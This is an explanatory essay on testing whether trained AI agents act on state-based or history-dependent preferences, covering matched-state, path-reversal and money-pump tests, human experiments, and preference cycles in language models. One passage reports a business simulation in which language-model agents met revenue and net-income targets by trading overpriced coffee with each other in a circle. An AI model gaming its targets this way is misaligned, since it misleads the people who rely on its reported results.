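# Do trained AI agents act on state-based or history-dependent preferences? The tests and the evidence

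## States, histories and three ways the past can affect a choice

An agent has state-based preferences if it ranks the situations it can bring about without regard to how it reaches them. It has history-dependent preferences if how it reached an outcome makes that outcome better or worse to it. The distinction comes from decision theory, the study of how agents choose or ought to choose. It matters for trained AI agents because nobody writes their preferences directly into them. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, while a language model learns mostly by predicting text, then from further training on its answers. In both cases, the designers choose the training signal, and an observer has to infer from the agent's behavior what preferences, if any, the training produced.

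An agent with state-based preferences drops a project as soon as its prospects no longer justify the resources still needed to finish it, while an agent with history-dependent preferences may continue because it started the project itself.

### A half-built bridge

Suppose an agent is in charge of a half-built bridge. It has 40 units of money left, finishing would use all of it, and the agent can either keep building or abandon the site. These facts make up the state, which is everything about the present situation that determines which outcomes are still reachable and how likely each is. The history is the sequence of states, observations and actions up to now. The agent could have reached this state by choosing the site and spending 60 units on the first half, or by taking over the site this morning from a bankrupt contractor. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from beginning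 to end, and either history can continue into one that ends with a finished bridge or one that ends with an abandoned site. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and a preference is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse.

Reinforcement-learning theory makes these ideas precise. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a loop in which the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation and a reward. The environment's state has the Markov property:

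$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_t, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

Anyone who knows the present state and action can forecast the next state as well without the past as with it. The agent usually does not know the present state, though. It sees only observations, and so it may do better by building a working state of its own out of its history. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accordingly defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities over actions, and treats "agent" and "policy" as the same thing. Every agent, on this definition, may act on its past. Whether it values its past is a separate matter, and two formulas show the difference. An agent with state-based preferences picks the action $a$ that maximizes

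$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(s_T) \mid h, a\,]$$

where $h$ is its history, $s_T$ the final state and $u$ a number for how good that state is. An agent with history-dependent preferences maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T) \mid h, a\,]$$

where $U$ scores the whole trajectory. In the formula with $u$, the history appears only behind the bar, as evidence about what will happen. In the formula with $U$, it is also part of what the agent evaluates.

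Suppose the finished bridge is worth 30 units to the agent and a ruin is worth nothing. Finishing then yields 30 units and abandoning yields the 40 units of unspent money, so a state-based agent abandons the bridge regardless of its history. Now suppose that every trajectory in which the agent abandons something it began is worth 15 units less. The agent that built the first half gets 25 from abandoning and 30 from finishing, so it finishes. The agent that inherited the site still gets 40 from abandoning, so it abandons the bridge.

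Researchers use both forms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from the more general one, expressing goals as a preference relation on probability distributions over finite histories. Most reinforcement learning uses a narrower form, a discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$, in which $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. The reward $r$ is called a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state and action. An agent that maximizes this sum cares about the route ahead, since each step's reward counts toward the sum. But the rewards it has already received are the same whichever option it takes next, so they don't affect its choice. When a tester compares its choices in one state after different histories, it therefore behaves like an agent with state-based preferences.

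*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard requirements for expected utility, and a fifth called Temporal $\gamma$-indifference. The fifth axiom in effect means that adding the same first step to two continuations can scale the gap between them but never reverse it. The penalty for abandoning one's own bridge violates this axiom, because adding "the agent starts the bridge" before both continuations reverses the ranking of finishing and abandoning.

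### Any behavior maximizes some trajectory utility

The claim that an agent maximizes some utility function $U$ is consistent with any behavior. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point against coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility can lose things it values, for instance by paying to trade in a circle. For any policy, we can define a $U$ that awards one point for each step at which the agent does what the policy would do given the history so far, and nothing for any other action. Over ten steps, following the policy earns ten points and departing from it earns at most nine. Even an agent that endlessly builds and dismantles a bridge maximizes a utility function of this kind. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) credits Shah and concludes that any observed behavior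 is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above every other.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already used the same trick constructively. It takes the set of all histories in which an agent behaves acceptably and defines a reward that the agent receives every few steps if and only if its history belongs to the set. If the set is not empty, a suitable reward function exists. The paper acknowledges that it is harder to determine whether a trained reward model could represent such a function.

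A reward that depends only on the present state and action can still make any deterministic policy without memory optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that one can define a reward of +1 for the action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. Even a utility function over final states, $u(s_T)$, is consistent with any behavior if the agent is indifferent between all final states.

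Evidence can therefore bear only on a restricted hypothesis, one that the tester writes down before looking at the behavior. For the bridge, it could be

$$U = u(s_T) - \lambda b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the agent abandons a project that it began and 0 otherwise. State-based preferences mean $\lambda = 0$. At the prices above, any $\lambda$ greater than 10 makes the agent finish its own bridge. A $\lambda$ of 5 leaves it walking away in both histories, so a tester who finds no difference has shown only that the penalty is small, and has to vary the value of the bridge to learn more.

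*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes the same precaution with a related question. It fixes a utility function first, in one example +1 for obtaining a piece of cheese and −1 otherwise, and then measures how goal-directed a policy is with respect to it. (A policy that does its utmost to avoid the cheese can score just as high, so the direction needs a separate check.)

Which restricted hypotheses to test first is partly a matter of judgment, and AI Impacts argues for simple ones. Suppose a creature is indifferent about whether to trade for red balls at any rate between ten and fifteen blue balls each. If something pushes it toward coherence, it will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. That seems right for agents that start out with ordinary aims such as points or money, but the argument rests on plausibility and no experiment supports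 it.

### Beliefs, preferences and processing

Suppose the tester runs the comparison, and the agent that began the bridge finishes it while the newcomer leaves. This is a history-dependent choice because the agent acts differently in the same state after different histories. But the past can affect a choice in other ways than through a history-dependent preference, so the agent may not have one.

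One way the past can affect a choice is through beliefs. The agent that dug the foundations saw that the riverbed was firm, and the newcomer did not. The first agent therefore expects less trouble with the second half and keeps building, though it ranks the final states exactly as the newcomer does. The two differ in their belief states, the probabilities each assigns to what it cannot observe, which summarize everything it has learned from its history. If the newcomer were given the survey of the riverbed, the difference should vanish.

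An agent's preferences can also depend on the past. Here both agents have the same survey and forecast, but the one that began the bridge still counts abandoning it as worse. Designers sometimes want such preferences. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a care robot that earns a reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. A pill at noon earns a reward or a penalty depending on whether the patient already took one at ten.

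Finally, the past can change how the agent processes its input without changing what it expects or what it ranks highest. For example, if a language model reads a site log that contains the words "continue building" forty times and then has to name its choice, the repetition alone could make it more likely to answer with those words. This category also includes presentation effects, which are changes in choice caused by the order, labels or wording of the input when the options are the same.

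A similar division appears in the design of reinforcement-learning agents. An agent with limited memory cannot keep its whole history, and *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) divides what it keeps into an aleatoric state, an epistemic state and an algorithmic state. The aleatoric state describes the agent's current situation, and rewards depend on history through it. The epistemic state holds knowledge about the environment. The algorithmic state can hold things unrelated to the environment, such as the reading of an internal clock. These roughly correspond to preferences, beliefs and processing, but a working agent mixes them. The paper's agent stores its knowledge as an estimated value for each action in each situation, along with a count of its visits, so a single number combines what it has learned about the world with what it is rewarded for. Its algorithmic state is only the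 time, and because its optimism and discount factor both rise with time, the same experience can change its estimates differently depending on when it occurs.

Forgetting is another awkward case. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes an agent that keeps a window of recent observations, adding the newest and dropping the oldest, so its history affects its actions only through what the window holds. If enough idle days pass on the building site, the survey of the riverbed drops out of the window, and the agent then decides as if it had never seen the survey. Its beliefs have changed because of a limit on processing, but a tester who checks what the agent once saw instead of what it still retains could mistake the result for a preference.

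### Fixing the state before the test

Whether a preference counts as state-based or history-dependent depends on which facts the state includes, so a careless choice of state can settle the question in advance. Thiébaux and colleagues explain how to convert a process whose rewards depend on history into an equivalent one whose rewards depend only on the state. Their small example has two states, which differ in whether some condition holds, and pays a reward only the first time it holds. A rule that uses only the current state cannot assign that reward. The designer therefore adds one bit that records whether the condition has held before, which produces four states, exactly one of which carries the reward. Policies for the four-state version can be translated back to the original process, where they have the same value. For more complicated rewards, reward machines use finite automata to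 record which relevant events have happened.

The bridge example can be redescribed in the same way. If the state includes a bit recording whether this agent began the bridge, the builder and the newcomer are no longer in the same state, and the builder's reluctance to abandon its own work becomes an ordinary ranking of states. If the state records enough of the past, no preference is history-dependent. Philosophers met this problem when they tried to defend transitivity (the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) by describing outcomes in more detail. Filipović takes up John Broome's observation that, without constraints, this strategy makes the requirements of rationality vacuous.

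A description that leaves out too much misleads in the opposite direction. If the tester omits the steel lying in the yard, an agent whose history includes a delivery will finish the bridge more often than one whose history does not. Any competent planner will therefore appear to care about its past.

By definition, a fact belongs in the state if it changes which outcomes are still reachable or how likely they are. Who began the bridge usually doesn't affect either. But who began it does matter if the contract fines that party for stopping, and the tester must then either remove the fine or include it in the state and keep it equal across the histories. A matched-state test then holds the state and the relevant information fixed, varies the history, and compares the agent's choices.

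The state is harder to define for a language model, because whatever happened earlier in a task reaches the model as part of its context, the text it receives before answering. If the whole context counts as the state, two prompts that report different histories are two different states, and the tester can't vary the history while keeping the state the same. The tester therefore has to specify which facts make up the task's state (half a bridge, 40 units left, a finished value of 30, the engineers' forecast), give them in the same words in both prompts, and vary only the account of the past. For example, one prompt might say that the model itself approved the project last year, and the other that a previous manager did.

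Even that one sentence may affect the model's beliefs, since a model could reasonably infer from the manager's departure that, for example, the project was already in trouble. Stating the forecast reduces this risk, provided that the model relies on it. The sentence also lengthens the prompt and shifts the position of everything after it, so a careful tester includes a control prompt with an equally long sentence about something irrelevant, such as the weather at the site.

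## Testing whether the route to a situation changes the choice made there

A matched-state test comes down to a comparison of two probabilities:

$$\Delta = P(a \mid s, h_1) - P(a \mid s, h_2)$$

Here $a$ is an action such as finishing the bridge, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two histories that lead to the same state $s$. A nonzero $\Delta$ means that the choice depends on the history. The tester can only estimate these probabilities, because language models and many reinforcement-learning agents choose partly at random.

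Suppose the agent finishes its own bridge in 62 runs out of 100 and an inherited bridge in 50 out of 100. The standard error of that 12-point gap, which is the typical size of the error from sampling alone, is about 7 points. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve, so the result is weak evidence. With 1,000 runs for each history, the same gap would be more than five standard errors wide. A tester can also split the runs from one history into two random halves. The halves differ only by chance, so the gap between them indicates how much the agent's choices vary when the history is the same.

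Even ten thousand answers to one pair of prompts reveal very little about the effect of histories beyond those two prompts. If a language model is set to always give its most likely answer, a stray comma could be enough to produce a $\Delta$ of 1. The tester therefore needs many wordings of each history and many different projects, and should judge the strength of the evidence by the number of scenarios rather than the number of individual answers.

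### What values on final states rule out

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024), a LessWrong post, works out when a pattern of choices conflicts with state-based preferences. At each time $t$, the agent sees the whole state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the next state. Only the state at a final time $T$ has value, which rules out rewarding the policy for whatever it does along the way.

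The proof works backward from the end. A state's value at an earlier time is the best final value the agent can still reach from it:

$$V[S,t] = \max_{S'} V[S',t+1]$$

where $S'$ ranges over the states the agent can move to from $S$ in one step. If the agent in state A can move to final states worth 5 or 8, then A is worth 8 one step before the end. If in state B it can move to final states worth 8 or 3, B is worth 8 too. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a state with the highest value available.

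Now take two different states at time $t-1$, from each of which the agent can move to either A or B. Suppose the policy moves to A from one of them and to B from the other. Moving to A is optimal only if $V[A,t] \ge V[B,t]$, and moving to B is optimal only if $V[B,t] \ge V[A,t]$. If the policy is optimal, both conditions hold, and so

$$V[A,t] = V[B,t]$$

An optimal policy that passes through A finishes in a state worth exactly $V[A,t]$, and likewise for B, so the two final states it reaches must also have equal value. If the policy's choices imply that final states X and Y are equally good, and also Y and Z, then X and Z are equally good. If these equalities connect every final state, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values all final states equally, and for such an agent every policy is optimal. Wentworth and Lorell also argue the converse. If the equalities leave at least two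 groups of final states unconnected, one can rank the groups by which the policy chooses over which, and the ranking supplies values for which the policy is optimal.

A simple example is a policy that always stays put in a world where the agent can move from any state to any other at each step. If this policy is optimal for values on final states, then any state X must be a best final state, because an agent in X could move to any other state but stays. The policy can therefore be optimal for such values only if all final states are equally good.

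The theorem assumes an agent without memory, so its policy can depend only on the time and the present state. But the argument also holds for an agent that remembers its past, provided it still sees the whole state. If, from the same state, the agent moves to A after one history and to B after another, both moves can be optimal only if A and B have equal value. In this setting, a nonzero $\Delta$ means that the agent is indifferent between the options, is making mistakes, or cares about something besides the final state.

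Wentworth and Lorell allow for mistakes by replacing exact optimality with a tolerance $\epsilon$. Opposite choices then imply that the values of A and B differ by at most about $\epsilon$. For example, an agent that often wastes a dollar can make opposite choices between outcomes a dollar apart, but mistakes of that size don't explain opposite choices between outcomes a hundred dollars apart.

Facts hidden from the agent are harder to deal with. Wentworth and Lorell warn that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof", because it no longer makes sense to assign values to the earlier states. Two histories can then lead to opposite choices only because they leave the agent with different beliefs, as in the riverbed example. The agent may even mark a sealed crate to inform its later self, which gives a purpose to an action that looks pointless. In such cases the tester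 has to match the agent's beliefs as well as its surroundings.

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that the theorem assumes utilities over outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually start with preferences and have to derive the utilities. This seems a fair criticism of the theorem's place in arguments about rationality. It matters less for testing whether values on final states can account for an agent's behavior, because a tester has to assume those values to see what behavior they rule out.

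The tester also needs a task in which different routes lead to the same situation. If the agent always starts in the same place and every route has its own ending, preferences over final states could explain any behavior. A permanent log of every move would give every route its own ending if the tester counted the log as part of the final state.

### Refusing the same trade in both directions

Suppose an agent holding an item X refuses to exchange it for another item, Y, plus \$3. On a separate occasion the same agent starts with Y and refuses to exchange it for X plus \$3. If the agent values its final holdings at $u(\text{item}) + \text{money}$, the refusals imply

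$$u(X) \ge u(Y) + 3 \quad \text{and} \quad u(Y) \ge u(X) + 3$$

Together these give $u(X) \ge u(X) + 6$, which is impossible. "Path-reversal test" is a descriptive label for this design, not an established name.

The tester adds the payment to rule out indifference. If the agent refused to swap X for Y or Y for X without payment, it might simply value them equally. An agent that is indifferent between X and Y should accept the swap to get the \$3.

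The contradiction doesn't depend on adding money to the value of the item. It is enough that the agent begins with the same amount of cash on both occasions and always prefers more money to less. Writing $\succeq$ for "at least as good as" and $\succ$ for "better than":

$$X \succeq Y + \$3 \succ Y \succeq X + \$3 \succ X$$

X would have to be better than itself. No ranking of final holdings can produce this pattern, however oddly it trades off items against money. (An agent that went on to pay for exchanges until it held X again would be losing money in a circle, which is a separate test.)

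Mistakes could still explain the two refusals. If the agent tolerates a loss of up to $\epsilon$ at each decision, the refusals together require $2\epsilon \ge 6$, so it must tolerate a loss of at least \$3 per decision. Raising the payment to \$30 would raise that minimum to \$30. The payment at which the agent starts to trade is also more informative than a single refusal, because it measures how strongly the starting point affects the choice.

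Several other explanations would leave the agent's preferences state-based. Exchanging may be costly. If each exchange costs the agent $c$ in time or effort, it refuses both offers whenever

$$c \ge 3 + |u(X) - u(Y)|$$

The tester can check this by making the agent do the same work whether it keeps an item or exchanges it. For instance, the agent could have to return the item to a counter and then ask for either that item or the other one.

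Or the agent may distrust the offer. Someone who offers it \$3 to swap one item for an apparently equal one might know that one of them is broken. If X and Y are each worth \$20 to the agent, and it believes a dishonest offer would leave it with nothing, a 14% chance of dishonesty is enough to make it refuse. The tester can reduce this suspicion by letting the agent inspect both items and telling it that a coin toss decided which one it received.

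The agent may also treat "X, which I had from the start" and "X, which I got by trading" as different outcomes. If keeping the original item is worth an extra $k$, the agent refuses both offers whenever $k \ge 3 + |u(X) - u(Y)|$. This is the same condition as when exchanging takes effort, so changing the payment can't separate the two explanations. The tester has to equalize the work, as described above, and see whether the refusals persist. Any remaining preference for the original item counts as history-dependent, unless who owned the item first affects what the agent can still obtain and so belongs in the state. People often demand more to give up an item than they would pay to get it, and this endowment effect is the usual reason for expecting such refusals.

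A language model might also refuse both trades because it tends to answer "no" to offers from strangers, whatever is being offered. Asking "Which of these would you like to end up with?" in half the runs would reveal this tendency.

### Experiments on people

Economists have run matched-state tests on people. Their designs are a useful model because standard theory makes a definite prediction. The principle of separability requires anyone partway through a decision problem to compare the remaining options, ignoring how they got there and what might have happened instead.

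Doubts about separability arose partly from the common ratio effect. In a questionnaire reported in *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010), 53% of participants preferred an 80% chance of £12 to £8 for certain, but 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. Dividing both probabilities by twenty cannot change the choice of anyone who maximizes expected utility. Some researchers have suggested that noise in people's choices could produce the effect, but Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues separated noise from preference in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* and found that a systematic preference remained.

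Anyone whose preferences depart from expected utility theory must violate at least one of a small set of principles about choice over time. One of these is separability, which says that a choice should not depend on events that can no longer happen. The economist Mark Machina proposed giving it up. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) explains his argument that risks a person has already borne can be relevant to what they should do now. Without separability, a person can let those risks affect their choice and so stick to the plan they made at the start.

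In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested which of four principles people violate when they show the effect. The principles characterize the effect's rival explanations, and the experiment used real money and did not assume that any of them held. Three versions of one problem illustrate the reasoning. In the first, a person chooses between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. In the second, the person first faces a 75% risk of leaving with nothing and makes the same choice only if they survive it. In the third, they commit before the risk to what they will choose if they survive. If people choose differently in the second version than in the first, separability fails, because the only difference between the versions lies in the past. If they choose differently in the second version than in the third, timing independence fails, which is the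 principle that it makes no difference whether one decides before or after the uncertainty resolves. The past cannot explain this second difference, because both versions have the same risk and the same prizes.

In the experiment, people violated timing independence. Starmer, one of the experimenters, called this surprising because nearly all models of dynamic choice assume timing independence. The evidence against separability was weaker, and Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer report the same for two later experiments on dynamic choice.

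The result matters for tests on AI agents. If a tester asks a model at the start of a project whether it would abandon the work halfway, then asks again at the halfway point, both the model's history and the time of the decision have changed. Any difference between the answers may be due to the timing alone.

Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, found an effect of timing by measuring bids instead of choices. They asked 40 students to bid for the right to play several versions of the same gamble. In one set, the mean bid was £4.51 when players would choose after part of the uncertainty had resolved and £2.42 when they had to commit in advance, although the possible prizes and their probabilities were identical. Hey and Paradiso point out that bids can differ even when choices do not, since a person might dislike having to commit and still choose the same option.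 Asking an AI agent to price a situation could therefore reveal a difference that testing its choices would miss.

The closest human counterpart to a matched-state test came later. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer recruited 377 people and randomly assigned each session to one of three histories. One group went straight to the choice between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. Another first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which would end the task with no prize. The third group first had to pick six of eight squares, one after another, when only one of the eight was a losing square. Both of these groups had a 25% chance of reaching the choice, but surviving six picks in a row should feel luckier than surviving one.

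| History | People who reached the choice | Share who took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk | 48 | 56% |
| One risk survived | 50 | 48% |
| Six risks survived | 46 | 52% |

On Machina's account, people who had survived a risk should gamble more, whereas psychological research on mood suggested that a run of luck would make them more cautious. The data supported neither prediction, with no significant difference between the groups (χ² = 0.67). Of the 144 people who made a choice, only 4 mentioned anything that had happened earlier when asked to explain it.

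The paper describes this as a clean and harsh test. It was clean, but with about 50 people in each group it could have missed a moderate effect. Among all those who survived a risk, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of history runs from an 11-point increase in the likelihood of gambling to a 23-point decrease.

Post and colleagues found that contestants' willingness to take risks on the television show *Deal or No Deal* varied with their earlier luck. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer object that lucky and unlucky contestants face different remaining prizes and receive different offers from the bank, so the study never compares the same decision after different histories. Logs of AI agents at work have the same problem, because an agent whose project has gone well usually has more money and time left than one whose project has gone badly.

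### Controls for a test on an AI agent

The bygones experiment used amounts chosen so that about half of the participants would gamble, which left room for an effect in either direction. A tester of AI agents should likewise set the value of the finished bridge so that an agent with no history finishes it about half the time. If the agent already finishes it 99% of the time, the effect of a history that makes it more inclined to build would be hard to detect.

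Chance, not the participants' judgment, determined who survived to make the choice. If an agent creates its own history, it will tend to begin the bridge in runs where it already thinks well of the bridge, and that opinion, rather than the history, might explain why it later persists. The tester should therefore assign histories at random.

Each participant also made only one decision for real money, because earlier decisions would have become part of the history of later ones. The same problem arises if a language model answers fifty questions in a single conversation. Testers can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each question, as long as the model has no memory that persists between conversations. They can also give the same model the same choice a thousand times, each time as if it were the first, which is impossible with people.

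The tester can also check whether the model relies on the forecast in the prompt by asking in separate conversations how likely the bridge is to be finished on budget. If its forecasts differ between histories, its choices may differ for that reason alone. The control prompt with neutral text of equal length shows how much of an effect comes from length. Finally, the tester can attribute the same decisions to someone else, which changes only who was responsible and keeps the events and nearly all the wording the same.

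The finishing rates below are invented, but they show how the versions work together:

| Account of the past | If only length matters | If the content of the record matters | If responsibility matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Neutral text of equal length | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Record of another manager's decisions | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Same record, as the agent's own decisions | 65% | 65% | 65% |

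A tester who ran only the versions in the top and bottom rows would see a 15-point gap in all three cases and could conclude that all three agents are reluctant to abandon their own work. Only the agent in the last column might be. That agent may instead trust its own past judgment more than a stranger's, and so treat "I approved this" as stronger evidence in the bridge's favor than "the previous manager approved this". Attributing the record to another copy of the same model removes most of that difference, because the copy's judgment is just as good.

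With a reinforcement-learning agent, the tester can restore the environment to the same saved state for every run while loading the agent's memory with different recorded histories. The neutral history should have the same number of steps as the others, since the agent's memory may change at each step even when nothing important happens. To separate responsibility from experience, the tester can choose the actions while the agent observes the same events. However, the agent may never have encountered such a history in training, so its behavior may reflect unfamiliarity. Prompts that credit a language model with decisions it never made have the same drawback. The tester can check for effects of unfamiliarity by repeating the test with histories the agent produced itself, matched afterward for state and information, but this brings back the selection problem that random assignment was meant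 to solve.

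## Testing whether an agent pays to go round in a circle

In a costly-cycle test, the tester offers an agent a series of trades that lead back to the item it started with, charges a fee for each, and sees whether the agent accepts them all. For example, suppose an agent has item A and \$100. It pays \$1 to swap A for B, \$1 to swap B for C, and \$1 to swap C for A, so it ends up with A and \$97.

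Suppose the agent treats each offer as the last and chooses by a utility $u$ over the item and money it ends up with. If it accepts all three offers, then

$$u(A, 97) \ge u(C, 98) \ge u(B, 99) \ge u(A, 100)$$

But an agent that prefers more money to less must rate A with \$100 above A with \$97. No utility function over final holdings satisfies both conditions.

Philosophers call an agent that keeps paying in this way a money pump. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a job candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a dean \$20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract again and is \$60 poorer.

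An agent's beliefs can lead to the same loss. An agent that sees only one offer at a time might buy B because it expects someone to offer something better for it. If it believes there is a 30% chance of a later trade worth \$10, paying \$1 for that chance is sensible, but it could be unlucky three times in a row and lose \$3. The tester can rule this out by announcing all the offers in advance. The agent then knows that accepting every offer will leave it with A and \$97, instead of the A and \$100 it started with.

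A drawback of announcing the offers is that an agent with truly cyclic preferences may not complete the circle. Suppose it would pay a dollar to get B instead of A, C instead of B, or A instead of C. If it thinks ahead, it realizes that it would swap C for A at the last step, so accepting the second offer would amount to giving up B for A. It prefers B, so it refuses the second offer and stops at B, having paid one dollar.

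### When the trip itself is worth paying for

An agent that values its trajectory can pay for the whole circle without making a mistake. It might like variety:

$$U = m + v n$$

where $m$ is its final money, $n$ the number of times it changes items and $v$ the value of each change. Going round the circle adds $3v$ and costs \$3, so the agent does it whenever $v$ exceeds \$1. Or it might want each item on its own day, for instance B on Tuesday, C on Wednesday and A on Thursday.

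Changing the order and timing of the offers helps distinguish these agents. The table shows the share of runs in which each would complete the circle, assuming it decides on each offer without considering later ones. In the last column, the agent trades vouchers and receives only the item on its final voucher, a week later.

| Agent | One offer a day, A→B→C→A | One offer a day, A→C→B→A | Vouchers, A→B→C→A |
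|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts or refuses at random | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| Has cyclic preferences | All | None | All |
| Likes variety | All | All | None |
| Wants each item on its own day | All | None | None |

These agents can all treat the same state the same way after different histories. The agent that wants B on Tuesday wants it regardless of what it held on Monday. The variety lover compares each offer with the item it holds, which is part of the present state. An agent that earns a Markov reward for every trade would also go round the circle forever. Paying to go round the circle therefore counts against preferences over final holdings alone, but the tester still needs a matched-state test to find out whether the agent's preferences depend on its history.

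*CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation in which language models run businesses in a coffee economy, shows how a target can make circular trading worthwhile. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each had a revenue target of \$20,000. They sold each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at \$1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price, so that each booked \$30,000 in revenue. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran one of the two firms with the same target, it declined the proposed trade.

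The two sales offset each other, so neither firm paid a net fee and the trades were not a money pump. The firms traded in a circle because doing so raised their revenue, which is a running total of sales, without changing how much coffee they had. The GPT-6 Astra agents also traded in a circle when their target was net income and the accounting rules left the overpriced coffee on the books at its purchase price.

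### Agents that pass without state-based preferences

An agent that refuses to pay for the circle may still have history-dependent preferences. The builder that dislikes abandoning its own bridge has no reason to pay for circular trades. An agent attached to its first item passes because it refuses the first offer, although it would fail a path-reversal test. An agent that values variety at 60 cents per change also passes when the fee is a dollar.

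The test also misses some inconsistent preferences. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. An agent could be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet prefer A to C. This violates transitivity, but the agent won't pay a dollar to swap A for B because it is indifferent between them.

An agent can also avoid losses by remembering what it has given up. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) describes such a policy for agents with incomplete preferences. These agents have a preferential gap between some options, so they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of \$10, adding a dollar to either pot makes it prefer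 that pot. But an agent with a gap between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is offered with the egg.

Let A+ be the egg plus a dollar, A the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. It starts with A+. The trader offers it B in exchange for A+, then A in exchange for B. The agent's preferences permit both swaps, but if it accepts both, it ends up with A when it could have kept A+. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has no preference would lose a dollar this way in one run out of four.

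Thornley's policy is never to choose an option strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. Once it has given up A+, it can't accept A, so it keeps B and avoids the loss. The policy gives different results for other histories, even though the agent holds the same item and receives the same offer:

| How the agent came to hold B | What the policy allows when the trader offers A | Share of runs in which it accepts A |
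|---|---|---|
| It gave up A+ for B | Only keeping B | 0% |
| It gave up A for B | Either | 50% |
| It started with B | Either | 50% |

The agent ranks A+, A and B the same way in every row, and its beliefs about what it would receive are also the same. Its choice depends on its history only through the rule it uses when its ranking doesn't settle the choice.

The middle row helps a tester distinguish this rule from two alternatives. An agent that disliked undoing its own swaps would also refuse A after giving up A. An agent indifferent between A+ and B would prefer B to A, so it would refuse A in all three rows.

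Thornley argues that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work backward from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down A and later had to choose between B and C. It preferred B, but the policy forced it to take C because B was worse than A. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, so it would not have turned A down.

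The argument needs the assumption about foresight. Without it, an agent might give up A+ for B, lose B in an unexpected fire, and then have to choose between A and nothing. If it ranks having nothing below A, both options are worse than A+, so the policy forbids both.

An agent can avoid the loss without memory. John Wentworth suggested a rule for this, which is to trade only for something strictly better than what one already holds. Thornley discusses the rule in a comment on *Why not subagents*, a LessWrong post that argues that avoiding such losses implies maximizing a utility function. Under this rule, an agent with A+ refuses B and loses nothing. However, if the agent starts with A and could trade A for B and then B for A+, it refuses B and never gets A+. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a formal choice rule meant to keep the agent from either accepting sure losses or passing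 up sure gains.

Wentworth's rule also complicates the path-reversal test. An agent that follows it might refuse to swap the egg for the album plus \$3, and also refuse to swap the album for the egg plus \$3. If the agent has a complete ranking, refusing an offer means it ranks what it keeps at least as high as what it turns down, so the two refusals contradict each other. But an agent whose ranking has gaps can refuse an offer without ranking the two options against each other. Seeing both refusals therefore rules out a complete ranking of final holdings, but not an incomplete one.

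### Cycles in the answers of language models

Researchers have mostly looked for cycles in language models' preferences by asking about each pair of options in a separate conversation. A model might choose B over A in one conversation, C over B in another and A over C in a third. These choices are intransitive, but the model paid nothing to make them, and it had no record of its earlier choices from which to detect the cycle.

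Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, using the deck-building card game Dominion. They drew 50 random sets of six cards and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long since superseded, which card in each pair they preferred. They then counted the cycles in the answers and asked the models whether they would change their preferences to remove a particular cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. Under all six wordings of the question, GPT-4 chose to remove the cycle every time, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

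The second result is hard to interpret. A model might give the same answer as GPT-4 just because it had read that cyclic preferences are irrational, and neither model had to give anything up when it agreed to remove a cycle.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study on 23 models. They had the models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 short descriptions they had written, such as "You receive a kayak". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and estimated how often each model preferred one outcome to another. For the largest models, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible answer patterns for three pairs are cyclic.

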